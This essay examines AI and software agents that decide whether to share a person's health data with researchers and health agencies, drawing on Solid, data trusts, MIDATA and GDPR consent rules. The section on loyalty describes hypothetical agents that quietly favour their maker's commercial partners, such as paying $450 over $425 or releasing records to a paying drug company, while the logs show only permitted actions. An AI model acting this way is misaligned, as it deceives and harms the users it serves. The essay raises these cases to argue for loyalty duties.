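# Personal Data Agents and the Decision to Contribute Data to Research and Public Health

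## What personal data agents are and what they are asked to decide

A personal data agent is software, or an institution using software, that controls access to one person's data and answers requests for it on that person's behalf. Here, "the owner" means the person the data describes, whether or not they legally own it. Requests may come from a new doctor, an insurer, an app, a university or a health ministry. Requests from research and public health are unusual because the owner often gets little direct benefit and most of the people who gain are strangers.

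For example, an owner might be 52, have type 1 diabetes and have once been treated for depression. They keep a personal data store, which is storage that they control and others can read only with permission. It holds their family doctor's record, their phone's location history and the readings of a continuous glucose monitor, a worn sensor that tracks sugar levels day and night. Two requests for this data arrive.

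Request A comes from university researchers who want ten years of the owner's glucose readings and prescriptions. They would analyse the data in a secure processing environment, a controlled computer system where researchers work on data without taking a copy away. Request B comes from a health agency during an infectious disease outbreak. The agency wants the owner's location and symptoms every day for 90 days.

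Neither request has an obvious answer. Request A sets tight conditions, but the prescriptions may disclose more than the researchers asked about. If the owner's depression treatment fell within those ten years and included medication, it is on the list. Request B covers only three months, but daily location data shows where the owner sleeps and whom they visit. The agency also cannot wait weeks for a reply.

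### How a personal data store works

Solid, an open protocol that the web's inventor Tim Berners-Lee designed, is a convenient example because its documents describe every step. Its central idea is to keep data apart from the applications that use it. Schneier, in *How the Solid Protocol Restores Digital Agency*, gives the case of a patient who lets a cardiologist see the heart records and some background, for a limited time, and nothing else. (Schneier is chief of security architecture at Inrupt, the company Berners-Lee co-founded to sell Solid software, so this is an insider's account.)

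The first step is to identify the participants. In the Solid Project's *Solid Protocol*, each participant has a WebID, a web address that identifies one person, organisation or piece of software. The university has one, and its analysis program can have one too.

The owner's data sits in a pod, short for personal online datastore. A pod resembles the folders on a computer, except that every file has a web address and a server checks permissions before sending anything out. The owner controls the data through these permissions, so the pod does not have to be in the owner's home. EDM Association's *One copy of the truth* (2026) collects written answers from a panel that included Berners-Lee. The panellists expect most people to rent space from a host they trust, and note that health data could stay physically with the family doctor.

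The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets web standards, is turning Solid's ideas into a standard. Its *Linked Web Storage Protocol 1.0* (2026), a working draft of 23 November, defines the format for access requests. A request names the storage, the party that wants access, the operations it wants (read, modify, create or delete) and, usually, the files or folders and any limits. A server that supports the format must handle five kinds of limit: the stated purpose, the date, the application doing the reading, the file format and the type of resource. Request A would translate roughly to "the university may read the glucose folder and the prescription list, for research, until a set date". The format has no field for the request's most reassuring term, that no copy leaves the secure processing environment. The closest substitute is the limit on the application, which could restrict access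 to the environment's own software. Beyond that, the owner has to trust whoever runs the environment.

The owner then decides, and may grant only part of what was requested. In W3C's example, an agent asks to read and create files, and the grant allows only reading. Inrupt's *Access Requests and Grants*, part of the manual for the company's commercial server, explains that a refusal is also recorded, as a grant with the status "denied". The manual also explains that a grant on a folder covers everything inside it unless the grant excludes the contents. If the prescriptions are in the same folder as the rest of the doctor's record, an owner who approves request A without excluding the rest also gives access to the notes on the depression.

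A grant is a record of permission. The university's software identifies itself to the server, which checks whether a valid grant exists; the software does not present the grant itself. On Inrupt's server, a grant is valid from its issue date to its expiry date, and only while the person who issued it still owns the resource. The server logs each read. The sample log entry in Inrupt's *Appendix* records which agent read which file, through which application, whose data it was, and when, to a fraction of a second. It has no field for why the data was read or what the reader did afterwards.

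Finally, the owner can revoke a grant. Under the W3C draft, this means deleting the grant, after which the server has to change its access rules to match. Revocation stops future reads but does not remove copies already made. If the owner agrees to request B and withdraws on day 30, the agency loses access to the remaining 60 days of data but can keep the 30 days it already has. The panellists in the EDM Association's document say "there is no technical prevention of copying" and propose legal terms instead. The owner and the recipient can attach these terms in the Open Digital Rights Language, a notation for writing permissions and duties so that software can read them. A recipient who promised to keep data for six months and kept it for longer has then broken an agreement. Somebody still has to discover the breach, and the pod's log covers only reads from the pod. The purpose limit is also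 hard to enforce, because a server can compare the stated purpose with the permitted one but cannot monitor what the researchers do with the data.

Pods are also not yet an established place to keep ten years of medical data. One questioner said that Solid had struggled with adoption for a decade, and the panel pointed to the W3C work and new interest from AI developers. Another had lost a pod in 2020 when its host shut down without warning. The panel answered that the free services of that time were experiments for developers, and that most hosted pods still are. The W3C draft's section on moving between storage providers is empty.

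### What an AI agent adds

Everything so far assumes that a person reads and answers each request, which is a lot of work. In the grant format that Inrupt's *Access Grants Endpoint* sets out, the purpose is a link to a document that somebody has to open and understand. A simple program can match the link against a list of approved purposes, but it cannot detect that a page headed "diabetes research" also lets a commercial partner use the data.

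An AI agent can read the page. It can then infer what the owner would want from earlier answers, stated wishes and whatever else it has about the owner, and it can issue or refuse the grant without a prompt each time. Schneier, in *Privacy for Agentic AI*, describes the product Inrupt is aiming at, an "agentic wallet", in nearly these terms: it would answer questions, make predictions and ultimately act on the owner's behalf. Schneier adds that this requires an extraordinary amount of trust. It does, and partly for a reason that has little to do with security. A tired owner who approves one bad request has made one mistake, whereas an agent with a wrong idea of the owner repeats the mistake on every similar request, and the owner may never see any of them. (Software is not the only possible delegate. An owner may also rely on trustees in a data trust, or on a consent manager that gathers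 permissions in one place.)

In *Toward Trustworthy Personal AI*, Spadea, Carta and colleagues observe that Solid developers have mostly treated pods as passive storage. They propose agents that run alongside the pod, each with its own WebID and cryptographic keys, so its actions can be traced and the owner can withdraw its powers without affecting other agents. A consent object would name the authorised agent, the data and the purpose. Where rules conflict, the system would deny access by default and the owner's policies would override an institution's. If the conflict persists, agents may propose something less invasive, such as sharing fewer data fields. For request A, that might mean offering the glucose readings without the prescriptions.

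So far this is a design. The paper's tests measure how well certain models predict, and were done before the full integration with Solid. None measures whether an agent gives the answers its owner would have given.

### What products do now

Inrupt announced a Solid-based wallet in July 2024. In *Data Wallets Using the Solid Protocol*, Schneier (2024) describes a wallet as more than a data store because its contents are meant to be used and shared, which requires a common standard and fine-grained permissions. In May 2026 the company opened its server to AI programs. Devendran (2026) explains in *ESS Version 3.0* that these programs can now read from, write to and request access to a consumer's store through the Model Context Protocol, a common way of connecting AI models to outside tools and data. The server logs every interaction. An outside company's agent must first ask the consumer for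 access, so a human still decides whether to grant it and can later revoke it.

Inrupt's assistant Charlie works on the data owner's behalf, an idea Berners-Lee wrote about some eight years before *Why Agentic Wallets™?* (Bruce, 2025) returned to it. According to Inrupt's *Charlie Makes an Appearance* (2026), Charlie selects the stored data relevant to a user's question, removes identifying details and blurs the rest before any of it reaches an outside AI model. SXSW London's *Meet Charlie* (2026) adds that the user can see what is about to leave. These controls are designed for chatbot questions. A chatbot can give decent advice from approximate figures, but the researchers behind request A need the true readings, and blurred ones could spoil their study. Inrupt's *Meet Charlie* lists three functions, none of which is deciding on research requests: collecting the user's information, assembling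 the relevant part for each task while recommending an AI to use, and disguising personal details. The public cannot use Charlie yet; Inrupt plans to release it through banks, telecoms companies and other organisations that customers already trust.

Another kind of agent is the consumer assistant connected to health records. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health in 2026, and users can upload medical records and connect wellness apps to ask about symptoms, according to *A Houston Methodist physician wants patients using ChatGPT Health* (Benton, 2026). Such apps fall outside HIPAA, the US law that governs how hospitals and insurers handle health data. Jordan Dale, the physician in the title, points out that few people read the policies that explain whether a company stores their conversations or trains models on them. A user who connects ten years of records has already disclosed a lot of health data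 before any university asks for it.

None of these accounts describes a product that accepts or refuses a research contribution by itself. Schneier comes closest, but he imagines patients making that decision themselves. They would contribute to studies that match their interests or conditions, and control what they share and for how long.

### Pools, defaults and appropriate flows

Saying yes to either request would put the owner's data into a pool, a collection of many people's data kept for research or public health under shared rules (some writers call it a data commons). Much of the data in a pool is there for secondary use, meaning use for a purpose other than the one it was collected for. Request A is entirely secondary use, because the doctor wrote the prescriptions to treat the owner and the sensor took its readings to guide insulin doses. Request B is only partly secondary use,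 because the phone's location history exists for other reasons but the owner would report the symptoms specifically for the agency.

Pools differ in how they treat people who give no answer. Opt-in pools include data only if the owner agrees, while opt-out pools include it unless the owner objects. The difference matters a great deal because so many people never reply. An agent always replies, so the default becomes what the agent does when it has little evidence of the owner's wishes. The deny-by-default rule of Spadea and colleagues works like opt-in.

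A permission, however it comes about, does not settle whether the sharing is appropriate. Nissenbaum (2019), in *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain*, defines privacy as the appropriate flow of personal information. An appropriate flow is one that fits the legitimate norms of its social setting. Most people would not mind a doctor passing their records to another doctor, to take the example in Bit by Bit's *6.6.3 Privacy*, and would mind a great deal if the doctor sold them to a marketing company. The data is the same in both cases. Nissenbaum describes a flow by five parameters, and anyone judging it has to fill in all five. For request A they look like this, next to the ordinary flow of the same data in medical care:

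| Parameter | Ordinary care | Request A |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | The owner, as a patient | The owner, as a research participant |
| Sender | Clinic, pharmacy or glucose sensor | The owner's agent |
| Recipient | Family doctor or diabetes specialist | University researchers |
| Information type | Glucose readings and prescriptions | The same, over ten years |
| Transmission principle (the condition on the flow) | In confidence, for treatment | With permission, for research, with no copy taken away |

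Only the information type stays much the same. Nissenbaum and Shvartzshnaider's *Privacy in Context / Interactive Glossary* says the next step is to compare the flow with the norms of its context and see whether it conforms, breaches a norm, or falls where no norm exists. Request A departs from the norms of medical treatment. It looks acceptable under the norms of medical research, where participants agree and researchers keep confidence, if the owner personally said yes. If software said yes based on a guess about the owner, it is hard to identify any settled norm. In that case, the method calls for a fuller evaluation of who gains and who loses, how the practice affects the owner's autonomy, and whether it serves the purposes of medicine and research.

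In her theory of privacy, Nissenbaum rejects the idea that notifying people and letting them choose is enough to respect their privacy. She also rejects any presumption in favour of withholding information, so an agent that refused every request would not be protecting privacy as she defines it.

Request B exposes a limit that Nissenbaum concedes. Norms attach to meaningful kinds of information, such as a diagnosis or a salary, and bare GPS coordinates do not seem to mean anything, so the norms do not cover them. They become meaningful once somebody plots them on a map and sees a phone at a psychiatric clinic every Tuesday. An agent judging request B therefore has to consider what the agency could infer from the coordinates, as well as what it asked for.

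### One person's risk and many people's benefit

If the data in request A leaks, or if someone recognises the owner in it, the owner bears most of the harm. If the study succeeds, people with diabetes benefit generally, including the owner, whether or not the owner's readings were in the pool. An agent that counted only the owner's material interests would therefore turn down nearly every such request. If all agents did this, there would be no pool, and everyone would be worse off, including the owners. An agent that weighed the whole public benefit against one person's risk would also choose badly, agreeing to almost any request because one person's risk looks small beside a benefit to millions.

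The benefit also depends on how many others join. In one test that Spadea and colleagues report, models that predicted financial distress from a single US state's survey data scored 33.3% on average on F1, a measure that penalises both missed cases and false alarms. A model trained across states without moving the raw data scored 42.2%, almost the same as one trained on all the data in one place (42.4%). The gain came from combining many respondents' data, and no single respondent accounted for it.

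The number of participants matters even more for request B if the agency means to trace contacts, because a meeting between two people shows up only when both share their location. If people join at random, the data would cover about one contact in a hundred when a tenth of the population takes part, and one in four when half does. The owner's 90 days of movements could be nearly useless or quite valuable depending on what other people and their agents decide at the same time, though the risk to the owner would be much the same.

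Some owners would gladly accept the risk to help strangers, and others would not. An agent's answer is right if it matches the owner's informed preference, meaning the answer the owner would give if asked and aware of the relevant facts. An agent commits a wrongful release when it shares data the informed owner would have withheld, and a wrongful refusal when it withholds data the informed owner would have shared. Wrongful refusals are easier to overlook because the owner may never learn that anyone asked for the data.

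## Choosing who decides for the owner

Instead of relying on software to answer requests A and B, the owner could use a registered consent manager, place their data rights in a data trust, join a data cooperative, or give data to a data altruism organisation. A data altruism organisation is a non-profit that collects donated data for purposes of general interest. Janssen, Cloete and Singh group data trusts, personal data stores and similar arrangements as "data intermediaries" because each puts another party between the person and whoever wants the data.

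Some of these delegates decide much more than others. A trustee decides for the owner whether to contribute data, while a consent manager only passes on the owner's decision.

| Delegate | Who decides | Duty to the owner | Who pays | How the owner leaves | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owner's own software | The software, within the owner's settings | Mostly what the contract says | The owner, or a company that distributes it | Switches it off and revokes its access | It may repeat a wrong guess or favour its maker |
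| Registered consent manager (India) | The owner, each time | Fiduciary duty under the rules | The rules leave this open | Withdraws consents and stops using it | It delivers requests without judging them |
| Data trust | Trustees, under the trust's terms | Undivided loyalty | Unsettled | Moves to another trust, if the data can move too | The law does not let people hand over all the rights trustees need |
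| Data cooperative (MIDATA) | An ethics council screens, then the owner decides | To follow articles that members control | Mainly grants and private investment | Stops sharing at any time | The owner still has to answer every request |
| Data altruism organisation (EU) | The owner picks the purpose, the organisation picks the projects | To keep to that purpose | Donors, grants and fees that cover costs | Withdraws consent | Its first commitment is to the cause |

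### What loyalty requires

A duty of loyalty obliges a delegate to act for the person it represents, not for itself or a third party. It differs from a duty to be careful, because a careful delegate could encrypt everything, check every applicant's identity, and still favour whichever researchers paid it most.

*AI Agents and the Law* (2025) gives a shopping example. A user asks an AI agent for an item under $500. The agent finds it at $425 and at $450, and buys it at $450 because the agent's maker has a deal with that seller. The agent has followed the user's instructions, and the user may never learn about the cheaper offer. A human agent who did this would breach the duty of loyalty.

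A data agent could fail in the same way. Suppose a drug company pays the agent's maker for each record the agent releases to it. The agent could approve that company's requests, all within the owner's stated limits, and turn away a university that pays nothing. An owner who checked the log would find only permitted releases.

Loyalty is harder to define when the request is for a donation. If it means protecting only the owner's material interests, a loyal delegate refuses request A. *Bottom-up data Trusts* (Delacroix and Lawrence, 2019) describes a broader duty to people's "interests and aspirations". That seems the better reading here, because an owner who wants to help diabetes research is badly served by a delegate who keeps refusing.

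### The case for data trusts

Delacroix, a legal scholar, and Lawrence, a machine-learning researcher, start from a harm that builds up slowly. Individual disclosures matter little, but over the years they form a detailed picture that other people use to judge someone. Hardly anyone has the time or knowledge to prevent this alone. Owning the data would not help much, because the owner would still have to understand and negotiate every set of terms.

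The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives people rights to see, move and erase their data. These rights have little effect when people use them one at a time. Delacroix and Lawrence cite a study in which some large organisations reported that they had never received an access request, although the right had existed for more than fifteen years.

So they propose that people pool their data rights in a trust. In a trust, trustees hold something for the benefit of others, and a court can intervene if the trustees abuse their position. The trustees of a data trust would negotiate with companies, hospitals and universities on behalf of everyone in it. The data could stay in a personal data store while the trustees exercise the rights over it.

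The legal form matters to Delacroix and Lawrence for two reasons. First, if a beneficiary complains, the trustees bear the burden of proving that they acted loyally and prudently. Second, trustees may take a fee for their work, but they may not otherwise profit from the trust or let their interests conflict with those of its beneficiaries. This second rule is why Delacroix and Lawrence reject the legal scholar Jack Balkin's proposal to make data-collecting companies into "information fiduciaries". They do not think such a company, which they compare to a doctor who earns commission on prescriptions, can give its users undivided loyalty while also owing its shareholders the greatest possible return on the data.

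The last part of the argument is that people could choose among trusts and switch when their views changed. Some trusts would open their data to public-interest research, some would seek the best price, and others would keep risk as low as possible. Medical researchers often ask for consent when a patient is facing the diagnosis of a serious disease. People could choose a trust while they are well, which is a better time to decide.

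A trust cannot match each member's wishes precisely. One for people who favour medical research would probably approve request A for all its members, including one who would have wanted the depression medication left out. That would be a wrongful release, even though the trustees were loyal to the terms. Delacroix and Lawrence accept that nobody will get a trust tailored to them alone. They would also let the law override the trusts in some cases, for example by requiring them all to share a certain kind of health data. If a government made such a rule for outbreaks, neither the owner nor any delegate would have much to decide about request B.

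They acknowledge several practical problems. The people most likely to join are those who already understand data, so the trusts could strengthen the least vulnerable. They suggest publicly funded default trusts for people who make no choice, with frequent reminders that they can leave, but warn that this is paternalistic. Leaving is also complicated, because smart devices often record several people at once and the GDPR lets researchers refuse to erase data if the loss would seriously impair their study. A trustee who mishandles data may be unable to pay for the harm, which raises the question of who should buy insurance.

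### The dispute over trust law, and the pilots

Legal advisers to the Open Data Institute (ODI), a British non-profit that promotes wider access to data, concluded in April 2019 that a legal trust cannot hold data because data cannot be property in the sense trust law needs. Hardinges, who ran the ODI's programme on data institutions, reports that they considered trust law "an inappropriate way" to impose a trustee's duties.

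Delacroix and Lawrence reply that a trust holds rights, and that the subject of those rights need not be property. For example, a trustee who holds a bank account for somebody else has only a right to payment from the bank, and nobody doubts that the trust is valid. A right to have data erased could be held on trust in the same way. Hardinges notes that the law professor Ben McFarlane made a similar argument in October 2019.

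The reply deals with the property objection but concedes that a trustee can use people's rights only if people can hand those rights over. The GDPR lets someone appoint a non-profit to complain or go to court for them, but it does not list the rights to see, move and erase data among those that can be handed over, so legislation would have to add them. The contracts and companies that the ODI's advisers preferred would face the same obstacle, because they too depend on a third party exercising people's rights. Whether a delegate can also give valid consent is a separate question.

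Hardinges thinks the ODI can continue its work without settling the argument, since other legal forms can impose independence and fiduciary duties. He notes that the National Trust, which looks after historic land and buildings in Britain, began in 1894 as a non-profit company. Delacroix and Lawrence respond that a contract cannot easily reproduce a court's power to supervise trustees and intervene. For an owner, what the arrangement is called matters less than what a court would do if the delegate betrayed them.

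None of the ODI's three early pilots put a trustee in charge of one person's medical record. The pilots ran between December 2018 and March 2019 with UK government funding. According to Pinsent Masons, one of the law firms that advised the ODI, one explored sharing video and audio from the wild to combat illegal wildlife trade, one looked at food waste, and one considered energy, parking and vehicle-charging data in the London borough of Greenwich. The ODI set up the food waste pilot to study data sharing between organisations.

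The ODI also intended them as temporary "alphas", early trials to find out what people and organisations need. The trials produced guidance, including a report by the public-participation charity Involve (2019) on how a trust could organise its decisions when data providers and users disagree about what the data is for.

A later round came closer to request A. In 2022 the Data Trusts Initiative, a research programme in which Delacroix and Lawrence took part, backed pilots involving family doctors' records, a Scottish birth cohort and the English fishing town of Brixham. The reason for the first pilot was obvious, since in 2021 the UK government had postponed a plan to open up the family-doctor records of 55 million people after critics objected that patients had no meaningful say.

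Aapti Institute and the Open Data Institute's *Enabling data sharing for social benefit through data trusts* (2021) surveyed 45 people who ran or studied data trusts and similar projects. It found that existing projects did many of the things people expect of a data trust, but that doing all of them remained difficult. Some respondents were impatient to see a real example. UK Biobank, which has held genetic data and samples from about half a million people since 2006, may be the closest large example. It is a charitable company whose directors act as charity trustees. They serve the charity's purpose, which is research, and are not participants' personal representatives.

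### A working health data cooperative

MIDATA is a Swiss non-profit cooperative that was founded in 2015 and was still active in 2026. People keep copies of their health data in encrypted accounts on its platform and can share this data with studies. Researchers at ETH Zurich and Bern University of Applied Sciences developed the open-source software.

According to MIDATA's *Frequently asked questions*, an account is free and gives its holder full rights over their own data. Membership costs a one-time fee of 40 Swiss francs and gives each member one vote in running the cooperative. The pool can therefore seem more democratic than it is. By July 2018, 8,100 people had registered for Ally Science, a pollen-allergy app that requires a MIDATA account, but registering did not give them a vote.

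A research proposal to MIDATA first goes to an ethics body. MIDATA's *Organization* lists three members of its Council of Data Ethics: a law professor who has led Switzerland's national advisory committee on biomedical ethics, a patient advocate, and a specialist in civic technology. Accounts of the next step differ. Aapti Institute and the Open Data Institute say the general assembly votes on each proposal, by simple majority. According to a February 2026 *New York Times* article quoted in MIDATA's *My Data*, members set general policy at the assembly and elect the ethics board, which reviews the requests. The *Times* version is probably closer to current practice, because MIDATA's summary of members' rights mentions elections, rules and the use of profits, but no vote on individual studies.

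In both versions, the account holder makes the final decision on each project and can stop sharing later. MIDATA acts as a delegate only by removing bad requests before they reach the account holder.

MIDATA does not pay contributors. It argues that payment would attract people without the condition under study and tempt others to report too often or incorrectly. This policy protects the quality of the pooled data, but the cooperative has to find money elsewhere. Aapti Institute and the Open Data Institute found that it relied mainly on private investment, including grants.

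Leaving is fairly easy, since a member who resigns by 30 September is out at the end of that year, and one who resigns later is out at the end of the next. Either way they keep the account. Joining may be harder, because membership is generally closed to people living abroad and people open an account by taking part in a current project. The owner with ten years of glucose readings therefore cannot simply deposit them and wait for a diabetes study.

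### Registered intermediaries in India and the EU

India has written the intermediary's duties into law. Rule 4 of its Digital Personal Data Protection Rules, in force since 13 November 2026, lets companies register with the Data Protection Board as consent managers. An applicant must be an Indian company with a net worth of at least 20 million rupees (roughly $200,000) and must have its platform independently certified.

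The rules require a consent manager to act in a fiduciary capacity towards the individual. It must avoid conflicts of interest with the organisations that want people's data, including those that arise through its directors' and senior managers' jobs or shareholdings. It may not subcontract its duties, and it must publish the names of its larger shareholders. For at least seven years, it must keep a record of every consent a person gives, refuses or withdraws, the notice that came with the request, and any sharing that followed. The person can see this record and ask for a machine-readable copy.

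The Board can suspend or cancel a registration. It must also publish details of the managers it registers, so an owner can check a company's status before relying on it.

One safeguard requires a consent manager to handle data in a form it cannot read. This protects the owner's privacy from the manager, but it also prevents the manager from warning the owner that two of the prescriptions in request A are antidepressants. The owner has to notice that or have other software that does.

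The EU's Data Governance Act, which has applied since September 2023, created two kinds of organisation. Data intermediaries connect people or companies with those who want to use their data. They must notify a national authority, run the service through a separate legal entity, and not use the data for their own ends. Intermediaries that help individuals exercise their rights must act in those individuals' best interests. Data altruism organisations are non-profits that collect data for general-interest purposes such as health care and research. Registration is voluntary, but those that register must keep records of who used the data, report every year, and make it easy for people to withdraw consent.

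Few organisations have signed up. One reported count is 27 intermediaries for the whole EU, and there are even fewer data altruism organisations. The conditions partly explain this. An intermediary has few ways to make money because it cannot analyse the data for its own profit or combine the service with a more lucrative business in the same company. A data altruism organisation takes on reporting duties and gets little more than a label in return.

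The European Commission's Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments proposed in November 2025, would loosen the rules. Intermediaries could choose whether to register, and would have to keep the service functionally separate from their other business, but no longer in a separate legal entity. Data altruism organisations would have less to report. European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of civil-liberties groups, objected to the whole package as a major rollback of digital protections. Lighter rules could bring in more intermediaries, and the duty of neutrality protects owners only if intermediaries take it on. But separating the people who look after the data from the people who would like to sell it is a weaker protection within one company than across two, and much harder for an owner to check.

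### A duty of loyalty for software

The owner's own software has the fewest special duties of any delegate, but it is the only one that could read every request within seconds. Jennifer King, a privacy researcher at Stanford, was an early supporter of delegating to software. In Stanford HAI's *Advancing the Case for Data Intermediaries* (2022), she described a "trusted digital agent", similar to an autonomous password manager, that would negotiate data sharing for its user, potentially including contributions to research that met the user's criteria.

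By August 2026 King was more worried about whom such agents would serve. Genasci Smith, Wu and King (2026), in *Designing Loyalty*, propose a legal duty of loyalty for the companies that develop and deploy AI agents. The duty cannot fall on the agent because software is not a legal person and has no assets to pay damages. They do not expect US courts to impose the duty on the companies under existing law, because agency law requires the person represented to have direct control over the agent's actions. So they want Congress to legislate.

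The proposal contains at least four obligations, and all of them matter to a personal data agent:

1. The companies would disclose commercial relationships that could influence the agent, such as a fee from a drug company for each record.
2. They would not let the agent steer users towards their own products or partners in ways that materially harm the users' interests.
3. They would use what the agent learns only to carry out the user's instructions, unless the user gave informed consent to something else. Training a model on the owner's glucose readings would need a separate yes.
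4. For certain high-stakes actions, or in sensitive fields that the law would list, the agent would need the user's express consent before acting.

The fourth could remove much of the convenience. If lawmakers put the release of medical records on the list, an agent could read and assess request A but would have to bring it to the owner every time. That would prevent many wrongful releases but cause wrongful refusals whenever a busy owner failed to reply.

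The duty would apply only to tasks the user had delegated, and would start in sectors such as health care and finance. Which data agents it covered would depend a lot on how the law defined health care. Inrupt plans to offer its assistant Charlie through banks and telecoms companies, and a data agent from a telecoms company could easily fall outside the definition.

Delacroix and Lawrence's objection to Balkin applies here too, because these companies have shareholders. Genasci Smith and colleagues answer that doctors and financial firms already balance duties to patients and clients against duties to shareholders. This answer is convincing if the owner pays for the agent, but much less so if the recipients of the data pay, because the company then earns more each time the agent approves a contribution.

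It is also uncertain whether anyone will enact a fiduciary duty for these agents. Marks observes in *AI Fiduciaries and the Law* that the information-fiduciary idea influenced scholars for over a decade but never took hold in law. The AI AGENT Act, a US Senate discussion draft from June 2026, would prohibit registered agents from benefiting their providers to the user's detriment, but it was still a draft when the Stanford proposal appeared.

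Enforcement would be difficult even with a statute. Kolt (2026) argues that incentives, monitoring and penalties, the usual remedies for disloyal agents, may work poorly on software that makes decisions nobody can interpret, at great speed and scale. Genasci Smith and colleagues partly agree, because users seldom see a disloyal choice and usually lose too little to justify a lawsuit. They therefore also want companies to report harmful incidents to the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, and agents to carry credentials that show whom they act for and what they may do. Outsiders would also need ways to test an agent's loyalty.

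### Which delegate for which request

Request A can wait, so it suits delegates that deliberate. A cooperative's ethics council could ask the researchers why they need every prescription and not only the diabetes drugs, and the owner would still have the last word. A large data trust could go further and make the narrower list a condition of access to any member's data. The university could ignore that demand if it came from one person, but not if it came from ten thousand. A data altruism organisation suits an owner who already wants to support diabetes research and is happy to let others choose the studies. A consent manager adds a reliable record of what the owner agreed to and a simple way to withdraw. The owner's own software can open the files, find the antidepressants and propose leaving them out.

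Request B is urgent and its value depends on many people joining at once, which is the best argument for a trust. Before any outbreak, trustees could agree on terms with the health agency, such as deletion after 90 days and no police access, and then answer for all their members on the first day. A cooperative could lose valuable time if it had to review the request from scratch. Approving a project of this kind is feasible, though, since MIDATA's allergy app already collects symptoms with location. A data altruism organisation devoted to public health would probably agree quickly, perhaps too quickly for an owner who has reasons to hide where they sleep. With a consent manager, the owner could say yes within minutes and withdraw on day 30 with proof of the withdrawal, but would have to judge the agency's promises alone.

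Software could answer request B immediately and keep watching for 90 days, stopping if the agency changed its terms. It could not negotiate those terms on its own. An owner could combine the two, with trustees negotiating the conditions and software applying them to data that stays in the owner's store. The trustees would then need the power to inspect and replace the software, since they would be responsible for its mistakes.

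## Checking what the agent may lawfully agree to or refuse

An agent's answer can match what its owner would have said and still have no legal effect. If the university behind request A relies on a consent that turns out to be invalid, it may have to stop using the data and delete it. An agent therefore needs to know which answers the law lets it give before it works out which one is best. In the EU, this depends on which rules apply. Under some, nobody may use the data until the owner says yes, and under others, researchers with a permit may use it until the owner says no.

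### Five tests for a yes

The GDPR defines consent as a freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous indication of a person's wishes, given by a statement or a clear affirmative action. Consent to the use of health data must also be explicit. Whoever relies on the consent must be able to prove it, and the owner must be able to withdraw it as easily as they gave it.

Suppose the owner has recorded a standing instruction, which is a rule for future requests: "Until the end of 2027, share my glucose readings and diabetes prescriptions with university diabetes studies that use a secure processing environment." Six months later, request A arrives. The agent offers the diabetes prescriptions but not the antidepressant ones, and the university accepts.

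Consent is freely given if the owner had a real choice and could refuse without suffering for it. This test applies to the moment when the owner wrote the instruction. If a telecoms company supplied the agent only to customers who switched on research sharing, the instruction would not be valid consent, however carefully the agent applied it. Request B comes from a health agency, and according to the GDPR's recitals, the explanatory notes that precede its articles, people can rarely consent freely to a public authority because the two sides are so unequal. An agent can't fix that inequality, so the health agency would do better to rely on a public-health law.

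Consent is specific if it covers a defined purpose. Recital 33 relaxes this for science because researchers often cannot fully describe their purposes when they collect data. People may consent to "certain areas of scientific research" if the work meets recognised ethical standards. "University diabetes studies" looks like such an area, but "anything that helps people" seems too broad. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, reads the recital narrowly, and its 2020 guidelines on consent call for a stricter interpretation when the data is about health.

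The requirement that consent be informed is the hardest for a standing instruction to meet. The Board's list of minimum facts includes who will use the data, for what purpose, what kind of data it is, and the right to withdraw. The owner could not have known in January that this particular university would write in June. The agent knows because it has read the request, but under the GDPR it is the owner who must be informed. The owner could solve this by naming acceptable universities in the instruction, or the agent could send the details and wait for the owner to agree. Sending the details and then sharing the data on Friday unless the owner objects would not be enough, because silence adds no consent beyond the original instruction.

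Silence is also not unambiguous consent, and neither is a box that somebody else has ticked. In 2020 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a case involving Orange Romania, a phone company whose sales staff ticked a box about storing copies of identity documents before customers signed their contracts. The court held that such a contract did not prove consent to the storage. Under the recitals, however, choosing technical settings can be a way to consent, and an owner who writes a clear rule into their own agent has done something similar.

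Explicit consent requires an express statement. A signed instruction that names glucose readings and prescriptions could qualify, but a switch labelled "support research" probably could not. A narrow instruction therefore has a reasonable chance of passing all five tests, and if it fails, the most likely reason is the identity of the recipient.

### Carrying out a choice and guessing one

Now suppose the owner has given no instruction. The agent predicts with 95% confidence that the owner would agree to request A, based on their participation in two earlier diabetes studies and their monthly donations to a diabetes charity. If the prediction is right, sharing would match the owner's informed preference. But it would not have the owner's consent under the GDPR, however accurate the model, because the owner has made no statement and taken no action about this use of the data.

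Many real cases lie in between. An agent told to help "diabetes studies" might receive a request from a study of eating disorders in people with type 1 diabetes. It has to decide whether the owner meant to include such a study, and the more it has to interpret the instruction, the less the choice is the owner's.

Consent is also only one of the GDPR's grounds for using health data. A university may instead be able to rely on a law that permits scientific research with safeguards. The owner's approval then gives permission to read the personal data store, and may also serve as the agreement that an ethics committee requires, but it does not have to pass the GDPR's five tests for consent. An agent's developers should find out which kind of approval the recipient needs before labelling it "consent".

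### Whether an agent's agreement counts

The main argument against letting an agent consent for a person is that software is not a legal person. *When an AI Agent Says 'I Agree,' Who's Consenting?* (Rida, 2025) explains that in European law an AI agent has no will of its own and can only express somebody else's. The GDPR's definition of consent supports this argument because it refers to the wishes of the person the data describes. Where the GDPR lets someone else consent, it specifies who, such as the parents of young children who use online services. The Commission's 2020 proposal for the Data Governance Act also stated that people could not delegate their GDPR rights to a data cooperative.

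But lawmakers removed that statement. The final Act describes the rights as personal and adds that people cannot waive them, which leaves some room for help in exercising them. Rida also points out that existing law can treat a program's click as the user's own if the program stays within its mandate, the authority the user gave it. The EU's new digital identity wallets could carry proof of the mandate for others to check. Rida's example is a record that lets an agent spend up to €100 on someone's behalf. A similar record could limit a data agent to sharing glucose readings with university studies.

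Rida is writing about contracts, which are only partly comparable to consent to data use. Contract law sometimes holds people to a deal that their representative only appeared to have authority to make, because the other side relied on that appearance in good faith. Consent to data use is meant to protect the person, and the recipient has to prove that it was given. A university that trusted an agent that overstated its authority would probably still lack the data owner's consent.

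An owner who spends twenty minutes writing careful instructions for an agent may also make a better-informed choice than someone who clicks through fifty consent requests and understands few of them. This is a good reason to change the law, but weaker evidence of what the law already allows.

The point about legal personality seems to me to prove less than it first appears to, and the rest of the argument doesn't need it. An owner can consent through software, just as they can by post, but they cannot have the software's judgement stand in for a choice they never made.

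### What the Spanish and British regulators say

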